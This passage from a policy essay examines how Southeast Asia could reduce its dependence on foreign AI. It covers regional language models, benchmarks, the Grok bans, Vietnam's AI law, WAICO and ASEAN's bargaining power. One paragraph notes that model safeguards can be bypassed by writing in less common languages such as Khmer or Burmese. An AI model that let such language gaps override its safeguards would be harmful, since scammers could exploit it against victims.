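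This record weakens the claim of dependence in one respect, because AI Singapore can evidently change suppliers within months. But it still needs one of them to produce a good open model. Alibaba trained the base of the 2025 Qwen version on 36 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which software splits text. The adaptation added only 100 billion Southeast Asian tokens, less than 0.3 per cent of the original amount.

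The best evidence of what developers inherit comes from AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). The team kept Nvidia's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because replacing it would have required altering parts of the trained model. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, it produces about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. The model can therefore take in less Khmer at once, and each page needs more computing. The team concluded that more training data could not fully make up for this. Noor and Kanitroj warned of this problem in early 2025, and these results show that it can be measured without relying on anyone's views on culture.

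Local institutions that adapt existing models can still do work that foreign companies may neglect. Yeo (2026) reports in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public* that the Indonesian company GoTo built its latest model on Gemma 3, then trained it on about 10 billion tokens in Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak. GoTo worked with a university in Sumatra to collect contemporary Batak text. Anyone can now use the model for free.

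David Lam argues for going further in Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, a 2026 commentary. He thinks a model trained from scratch, such as Malaysia's ILMU, gives a country the most protection if foreign suppliers change their terms. (He credits only Malaysia with this approach, but PhoGPT and the first SEA-LION were also trained from scratch.) But he warns that too few people may use such models to justify the expense, particularly in small countries. A government gains little from funding its own model if its citizens use ChatGPT instead.

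### If foreign models learn the languages

Foreign models have also improved. In an early test that Noor and Kanitroj cite, ChatGPT translated none of 30 sentences correctly from English into Sundanese, a language of western Java. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in 12 Southeast Asian languages, including Sundanese. Eight of the 12 were low-resource languages, which have little good digital text or labelled data for training.

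| Model | Mathematics, English | Mathematics, low-resource languages | Science, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 92.8 | 83.3 |
| SEA-LION v4 (27B) | 96.0 | 83.8 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 96.0 | 83.6 | 71.5 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. The leading commercial models scored only a few points lower in mathematics in the low-resource languages than in English, and all three beat SEA-LION by a clear margin. SEA-LION did about as well as Gemma 3, so regional training added almost nothing on these tasks. Regional training can add more when the base model is weaker. On SEA-HELM, a set of regional language tests, the larger SEA-LION version 4.8 scored 63.4, against 49.3 for the Nvidia model it was built on.

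However, *DeepSEA* measures language better than culture. Most of its questions are translations from English, and an arithmetic problem about apples is much the same in Lao. Han and colleagues also found that models reasoned better when they worked through a problem in English. The benchmark covers 12 languages in a region with more than 1,200.

Scores are less even on *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of cultural understanding in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another. In one set of results for Southeast Asian languages, GPT-5.4 scored about 91 out of 100 on one country's culture and 61 on another's. Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 68 to 96. The test itself relies on foreign sources, since it was built from Wikipedia and additional material generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A model could therefore score well while knowing only what Wikipedia's editors have written about Southeast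 Asia.

Noor's warning about colonial records concerns errors that such tests could miss. In the 2025 essay, she says people in the region have internalised ethnic categories and stereotypes from official documents. Text by Southeast Asians may therefore repeat them, and a developer who simply collects more local text could make a local model more prejudiced. Noor and Kanitroj give a related example from Bali, where historical writing does not separate history from myth in the Western way. A model might describe these texts as legends in flawless Balinese and would still get full marks on a language test. Noor bases her argument in the essay on history and does not measure how often models make such mistakes.

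Each release of better multilingual models weakens Noor's argument that foreign AI works badly in the region's languages. A Sundanese speaker who wants help with homework, for example, no longer needs a regional model just to be understood. But Noor's argument about control still holds, because companies abroad still decide which languages a model supports, which topics are off limits and how much it costs, and a better product gives people more reason to rely on those companies.

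Noor and Kanitroj also value local models for the skills people gain by building them. Engineers and officials who have trained a model know what to demand from a foreign supplier, whether or not their own model outperforms others on benchmarks. But Noor and Kanitroj do not see having more models as valuable in itself. Many Southeast Asians cannot speak their own communities' languages fluently, and they ask whether the money would be better spent on teaching people those languages.

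### Which risks come first

Priorities differ on AI's risks as well as on growth and language. Anthony and colleagues write that the main AI risks in the Global South today have more to do with long-standing extraction, exclusion and marginalisation than with the systemic failures that much Northern AI safety work focuses on. Their example is contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review hundreds of items a day for AI companies, some of them horrific, often with little or no counselling. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, similarly objects that the safety debate has concentrated on speculative existential risks and paid too little attention to present harms.

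Failures of advanced AI systems are a concern for Southeast Asia as well as the global North. A cyberattack that uses AI can cross borders, and many Southeast Asian countries have fewer resources for defence than North America or Europe. They could suffer badly from systems they did not build and whose safeguards they had no part in choosing. On Noor's reasoning, that gives them a strong claim to a say in AI safety.

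Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, argue that the region has knowledge that safety researchers elsewhere lack. Criminal groups run large scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and a realistic estimate of how much AI would help them has to consider how they work. When Ee and Kraprayoon wrote, an AI agent in one trial could complete a scam from start to finish only 36 per cent of the time. Agents have since become much more capable, which makes it more pressing to draw on the region's knowledge.

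People can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a less common language, so criminals anywhere can exploit a gap in Khmer or Burmese. Southeast Asian researchers are well placed to find such gaps, and some have already built a safety filter for Thai. Local models need the same attention. AI Singapore states on the page for its May 2026 model, *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to whoever uses it.

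The two sets of risks overlap more than the dispute suggests. Many of the people who work in the scam centres are victims of trafficking, so a tool that makes scams more profitable could increase the exploitation that Anthony and colleagues want governments to address first. Noor and Manantan had themselves criticised the region's governments for saying so little in public about the ethics of AI in policing and defence. The two sets of risks do compete for money and staff. Testing a model for dangerous answers in Khmer does not help a content moderator in Manila who needs counselling, and a small ministry may have enough people for only one of these jobs.

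## How countries outside the West could help write the rules

The 2024 Carnegie paper proposes steps that governments could take before poorer countries have built their own AI industries. Most of the proposals rely on things the Global South already has, such as large markets and first-hand knowledge of what goes wrong. The proposals differ a good deal in how much pressure they would put on companies or Washington.

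### Bargaining over markets and taxes

The strongest proposal is to set conditions on market access. Anthony and colleagues argue that technology companies want growing markets enough to accept such conditions. India, for example, makes platforms liable for harmful content their users post, and the companies comply because they want Indian users.

Smaller countries are less able to make demands, especially about tax, because tax demands can anger Washington as well as put off investors. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies. The paper therefore recommends that countries negotiate together, including at the OECD, which strongly influences international tax rules. Under one OECD decision, a country cannot tax certain multinationals if its market is worth less than €1 million to them.

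Other countries can undercut joint bargaining. If ten countries agree to tax a cloud company, an eleventh can attract its next data centre by offering an exemption. The paper does not explain how a coalition would stop this, but it suggests attaching AI to arrangements that members already value, such as the African Continental Free Trade Area. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, a September 2026 commentary, makes a similar argument for Asia. Members have a reason to follow an AI rule if their trade access depends on it. ASEAN's planned Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a treaty that will include AI provisions, could work this way.

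The bans on Grok are the best evidence that market access works as leverage. In late December 2025 xAI released a feature that let users make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines judged the company's first fixes inadequate and blocked the chatbot. They lifted the bans after xAI put new restrictions on image generation, according to Fulcrum. Regulators in Britain and the European Union were also pressing xAI, so the three governments may not deserve all the credit. The three acted separately, without waiting for ASEAN. A ban suits a case like this, where the harm is obvious and people can easily do without the product. A government would find it much harder to block a cloud service that its hospitals use.

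### Standards bodies and complaints

Technical standards offer a less visible way to shape the rules. Anthony and colleagues want the American and European standards agencies to seek out Global Majority views, and governments in the Global South to pick the international drafts where their experience matters most. They also ask for training, because familiarity with the process varies. Countries can influence a draft with evidence. For instance, an engineer who shows that a proposed accuracy test misses most errors in Lao gives the drafters a reason to change it. But drafting takes years, and Anthony and colleagues say that current standards lean towards industry. A ministry that can afford one trip a year will have trouble keeping up with companies that pay staff to attend every meeting.

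The paper suggests that companies connect their regional sales offices to their responsible-AI teams at headquarters, so that complaints don't stop at the sales office. It also recommends that American agencies work with consumer and competition authorities in the Global South on a system for reporting harm. Neither arrangement would oblige companies to fix anything, but a shared record of complaints would still help because it could show, for example, that a problem one customer had in Manila had also happened in Nairobi.

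Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, proposes a more forceful version that relies on local buyers. A regulator may struggle to reach a developer in California, but it can inspect the bank or hospital that bought the model. Kashyap wants these institutions to test systems in their own languages and on their own customers, and to sign contracts that require suppliers to report incidents, give notice of updates and let the buyer suspend use. Singapore's financial regulator already expects banks to check their AI systems, although its guidance is not binding. If a supplier refuses to disclose its test results, the bank can limit its use of the product or do without it.

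Vietnam has put some of this into law. Its AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must keep a contact point in the country, and those whose systems need certification must have a commercial presence or a representative there. Two days before the law took effect, an American industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. Vietnam went ahead, though systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. It is too early to tell whether Vietnam can enforce the law.

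### Exchanges among Southern countries

Anthony and colleagues also want countries and communities in the Global South to learn from one another. Kenya protects indigenous knowledge by law, for example, and Māori groups have experience with data licences. Together they could draft model agreements on consent and on the right to opt out of particular uses. The paper also recommends "track 1.5" meetings, in which officials and outside experts talk informally, so governments can work out a position before negotiating with a stronger party.

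In her April 2025 commentary for APLN, Noor gives an example of what such exchanges could pass on. A technical team in Colombia planned to automate *calado*, a traditional form of embroidery. After working with the embroiderers, the team realised that its machine would devalue and replace them, so it instead built an interface on which they could try out patterns before sewing them by hand. The embroiderers influenced the design because the team consulted them before building anything.

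Exchanges are easy to arrange, but they put no pressure on those who don't take part. In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries met in Bangkok and adopted a declaration in favour of AI sovereignty, meaning control over the data, computing and models within their borders. The declaration may help these countries agree on what to ask for, but they still need to give companies a reason to listen.

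### Duties on American exporters

In 2024 Anthony and colleagues argued that the United States, as a leading exporter of AI, had a special responsibility for harm abroad. They suggested that it use export controls or trade agreements to stop companies from dictating terms. It could also press companies to follow the UN's principles on business and human rights when they hire data workers or sell products. The US government can compel American companies in ways that the Indonesian government cannot, so these duties could have achieved more than any other proposal, but only if the US government wanted to impose them.

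The United States has since dropped much of the policy behind this part of the plan. The paper recommended that Washington extend abroad the approach of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Blueprint, which was non-binding, lapsed with Biden's administration. The paper also suggested that the US AI Safety Institute help build the system for reporting harm. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its work towards security and competitiveness. The paper called for development agencies to pay local groups to find and reduce harm, but the United States closed its main development agency, USAID, in July 2025.

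American diplomacy has also changed. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) describes cuts to the State Department's cyber diplomacy and an American withdrawal from two international groups, one that promotes rights online and one that trains governments in cybersecurity. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a White House adviser said the aim was that "the world uses the American AI stack", from chips upwards. The proposals for Southern governments are less affected by these changes because they never needed American approval, although tax now carries a greater risk of retaliation.

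### The precedent of cyber norms

Noor has seen Southeast Asia take up international rules fairly quickly before. In the 2022 interview with Carnegie Council, she described a UN group of governmental experts that negotiated norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Only three of ASEAN's then ten members, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, had taken part, which she called a start but not a great one. Although she joked about ASEAN's slowness, she said it had moved rather fast on these norms since 2018. Singapore led the effort, and training programmes taught officials across the region what they were expected to do under the norms.

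The ASEAN precedent shows that a region can prepare its officials without waiting for every member to get a seat in the talks, and that one well-resourced member can help the others move faster. It is weaker evidence that a region can help write the rules. In 2018 ASEAN's ministers agreed in principle to 11 norms that UN experts had settled three years earlier, and their officials then learned to apply that finished text. Noor recognized this gap and said the region still had to work out what it would mean to represent ASEAN's principles in such talks.

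Singapore's ambassador went on to chair the larger UN working group on the same subject, which was open to all member states, from 2021 to 2025. The chair of such a group prepares drafts and looks for wording that everyone can accept, and so has much more influence over the text than one of the experts does. But a chair who openly favoured one region would soon lose the others' trust.

### Chip exports and Malaysia's year as chair

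Noor's April 2025 commentary is about a US export rule that Southeast Asia had no part in making. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days, sorting countries into three groups by their access to advanced AI chips and models. Close allies had the most access, countries such as China had the least, and most ASEAN members fell into the middle group, which could buy American technology up to a cap set by Washington.

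The cap mattered because governments had tied their growth plans to AI. Malaysia, which handles about 13 per cent of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing, had signed a 10-year, $250 million agreement with the chip designer Arm to move into design. Noor credited Southeast Asia with turning the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to its advantage, but asked whether ever more data centres made sense in a warming region. She urged Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year under the theme "Inclusivity and Sustainability", to make ASEAN's commitment to "people-centred, people-oriented" policy the guiding principle for AI, so that governments would start from social needs and then choose the technology.

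In May 2025, weeks after the commentary appeared, the US Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule. This was good news for Malaysia's chip buyers, but it supports Noor's complaint about power, because one American administration restricted most of ASEAN and the next lifted the restriction, while Southeast Asian governments had no vote on either decision.

### Shaping rules with China

By the end of 2025 Noor was arguing for more active engagement with Beijing. In *ASEAN-China Digital Cooperation*, Noor (2025) calls disengagement from China "a nonstarter", because Chinese companies already supply so much of the region's technology. She wants ASEAN to scrutinise joint projects more closely, deal with China as a "united front", and help shape AI rules as an "active stakeholder rather than a passive recipient of norms". Researchers, regulators, companies and civil society groups from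 both sides could study AI's effects in emerging economies and design ways to hold people accountable for harm.

ASEAN could exchange one dependence for another, a risk Noor partly anticipates. She warns that relying heavily on China could weaken ASEAN in a crisis, such as one in the South China Sea, and mentions espionage and sabotage. She recommends that ASEAN countries share standards, pool their regulators' expertise, and add provisions on transparency and dispute procedures to their trade agreement with China.

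Buyers can add Chinese suppliers without dropping American ones, and the wider choice can help them, as it helped the region's model developers. But the suppliers often do different jobs. In Indonesia, Huawei supplied nearly 70 per cent of telecom operators' core infrastructure in 2025, while people mostly used American AI services such as ChatGPT, according to a chapter by Fitriani and Pieter Pandie in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, a collection edited by Nachiappan (2026). Indonesia therefore depends on both countries, since an AI service cannot replace telecom infrastructure.

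Basu thinks China wants AI governance to entrench state control, and warns that its language models may carry political filtering abroad. Noor's proposal for joint accountability would therefore be a useful test of whether China will let ASEAN help shape the rules. A mechanism that let civil society groups investigate Huawei or Alibaba would give ASEAN real influence. If Beijing accepted only seminars and training, that would show ASEAN still had little say.

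Part of that test began on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026) reports that five of them belong to ASEAN: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. The organisation is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), though the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the launch. "Every nation needs a seat at the table", he said in a speech there, as quoted in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

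In May, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions. The signatures have since made that judgement out of date, though signing does not commit a country to China's view of the state. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Central European institute, includes different views of what WAICO will do. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects it to make China's approach seem normal, so that members then promote that approach in more important forums. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, thinks WAICO mostly gathers existing Chinese programmes under one name, and notes that little is known about its funding or how it will work. If those details are still unsettled, now is the best time for the five ASEAN founders to ask for what they want.

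### Whether smaller groups act faster

While 29 countries were founding an organisation, the countries with the leading laboratories could act on those laboratories directly. On 29 September 2026, American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

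The United Nations has moved more slowly. Its members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but took until August 2025 to settle how these would work. They planned the dialogue's first full meeting for July 2026. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without prescribing policy. Every state can join the dialogue, but the dialogue cannot make binding rules.

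For some risks, this difference in speed is a good reason to let a small group of states act first. If a laboratory is about to release a dangerous model, its host government can intervene, while Indonesia can at most try to keep the model out. Waiting for more than 190 states to agree could leave everyone, including Indonesians, less safe.

However, a fast agreement protects only against the dangers its drafters have in mind. Phar and Li (2026) make this point in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* about a crisis line between Washington and Beijing, which they think would do little to protect Southeast Asia from the side effects of advanced AI. Consultation can also be quick. The standards due in January could require companies to record complaints from abroad, a clause that would take an afternoon to draft. In November Trump offered to work with ASEAN countries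 on superintelligence, and spoke of jobs, science and medicine, according to The Star's *Trump offers to work with Asean on superintelligence* (2026). An ASEAN government could ask for such a clause in return for cooperating.

Smaller countries can also move quickly. Vietnam passed its AI law in December 2025, and it took effect less than three months later. According to the Lowy Institute's commentary, regional groups can also be quicker than global ones, because a few states with similar aims can agree sooner. This fits the EU better than ASEAN, whose members often have different aims.

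### Whether ASEAN can speak as one

ASEAN has 11 members since Timor-Leste joined in 2025, and it works by consensus. Six of them account for nearly 98 per cent of its digital economy. Jose Miguelito Enriquez, in another chapter of the collection Nachiappan edited, writes that ASEAN has relied on voluntary guidance because it is easier to update, suits countries with unequal resources, and avoids binding rules that some members could not enforce. ASEAN published a guide to AI governance in 2024, extended it to generative AI in 2025 and then added a roadmap to 2030. Enriquez sees this as proof that countries with limited resources can still make their own choices, but concedes that members can easily put national ambitions ahead of guidance that nobody enforces.

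Recent events give some support to the sceptics. In June 2026 Indonesia urged its neighbours to develop a joint framework for AI (Astro Awani, *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama*, 2026). In the same month Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, set out plans that centre on AI adoption by businesses and easier movement of data across borders (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). Noor has criticised this emphasis on growth for years.

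ASEAN members have also joined different international groups. Five joined WAICO, while Singapore signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains among trusted partners. At a September 2026 discussion reported in *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (Aqil, 2026), speakers described the region as caught between the United States and China. Having members in both groups could give ASEAN more information and contacts if members share them, but it makes a common position towards China harder to reach.

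However, much of what Noor wants does not need all 11 ASEAN governments. The three countries that blocked Grok have more than 400 million people between them and had already agreed on a narrow demand. Similar small coalitions could press companies on child safety or incident reports while ASEAN continues with its guides. The poorest members might gain little, since a company can change its product in Indonesia without changing it in Laos. Tax would need a wider group, because any country left out could undercut the rest.

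### From a seat to a changed text

Guterres spoke of seats, which are easy to count, but a delegation can attend talks for years without changing the text. To show that a government influenced a text, one would compare an early draft with the final version and trace a change to that government's request. Anthony and colleagues give no such example for an international AI rule, and Noor's account of the cyber talks covers who took part and how officials prepared.

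A state outside the West can also put its priorities into an international text on AI by writing the first draft. In 2024, as Basu describes, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. But China is one of the two leading producers of AI, so its success is weak evidence of what Laos or Malaysia could do.

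A treaty on patents offers a better precedent for smaller states. In 1999 Colombia proposed at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, that patent applicants be required to disclose the origin of the genetic resources they used. In May 2024 the agency's members adopted a treaty that requires this disclosure and extends the requirement to the traditional knowledge of indigenous peoples. The Carnegie paper raises a closely related fear, that companies will use AI to turn such knowledge into new drugs. Developing countries got their demand into a binding treaty, but it took 25 years, and the treaty still needed 15 countries to ratify or join it before it could take effect.
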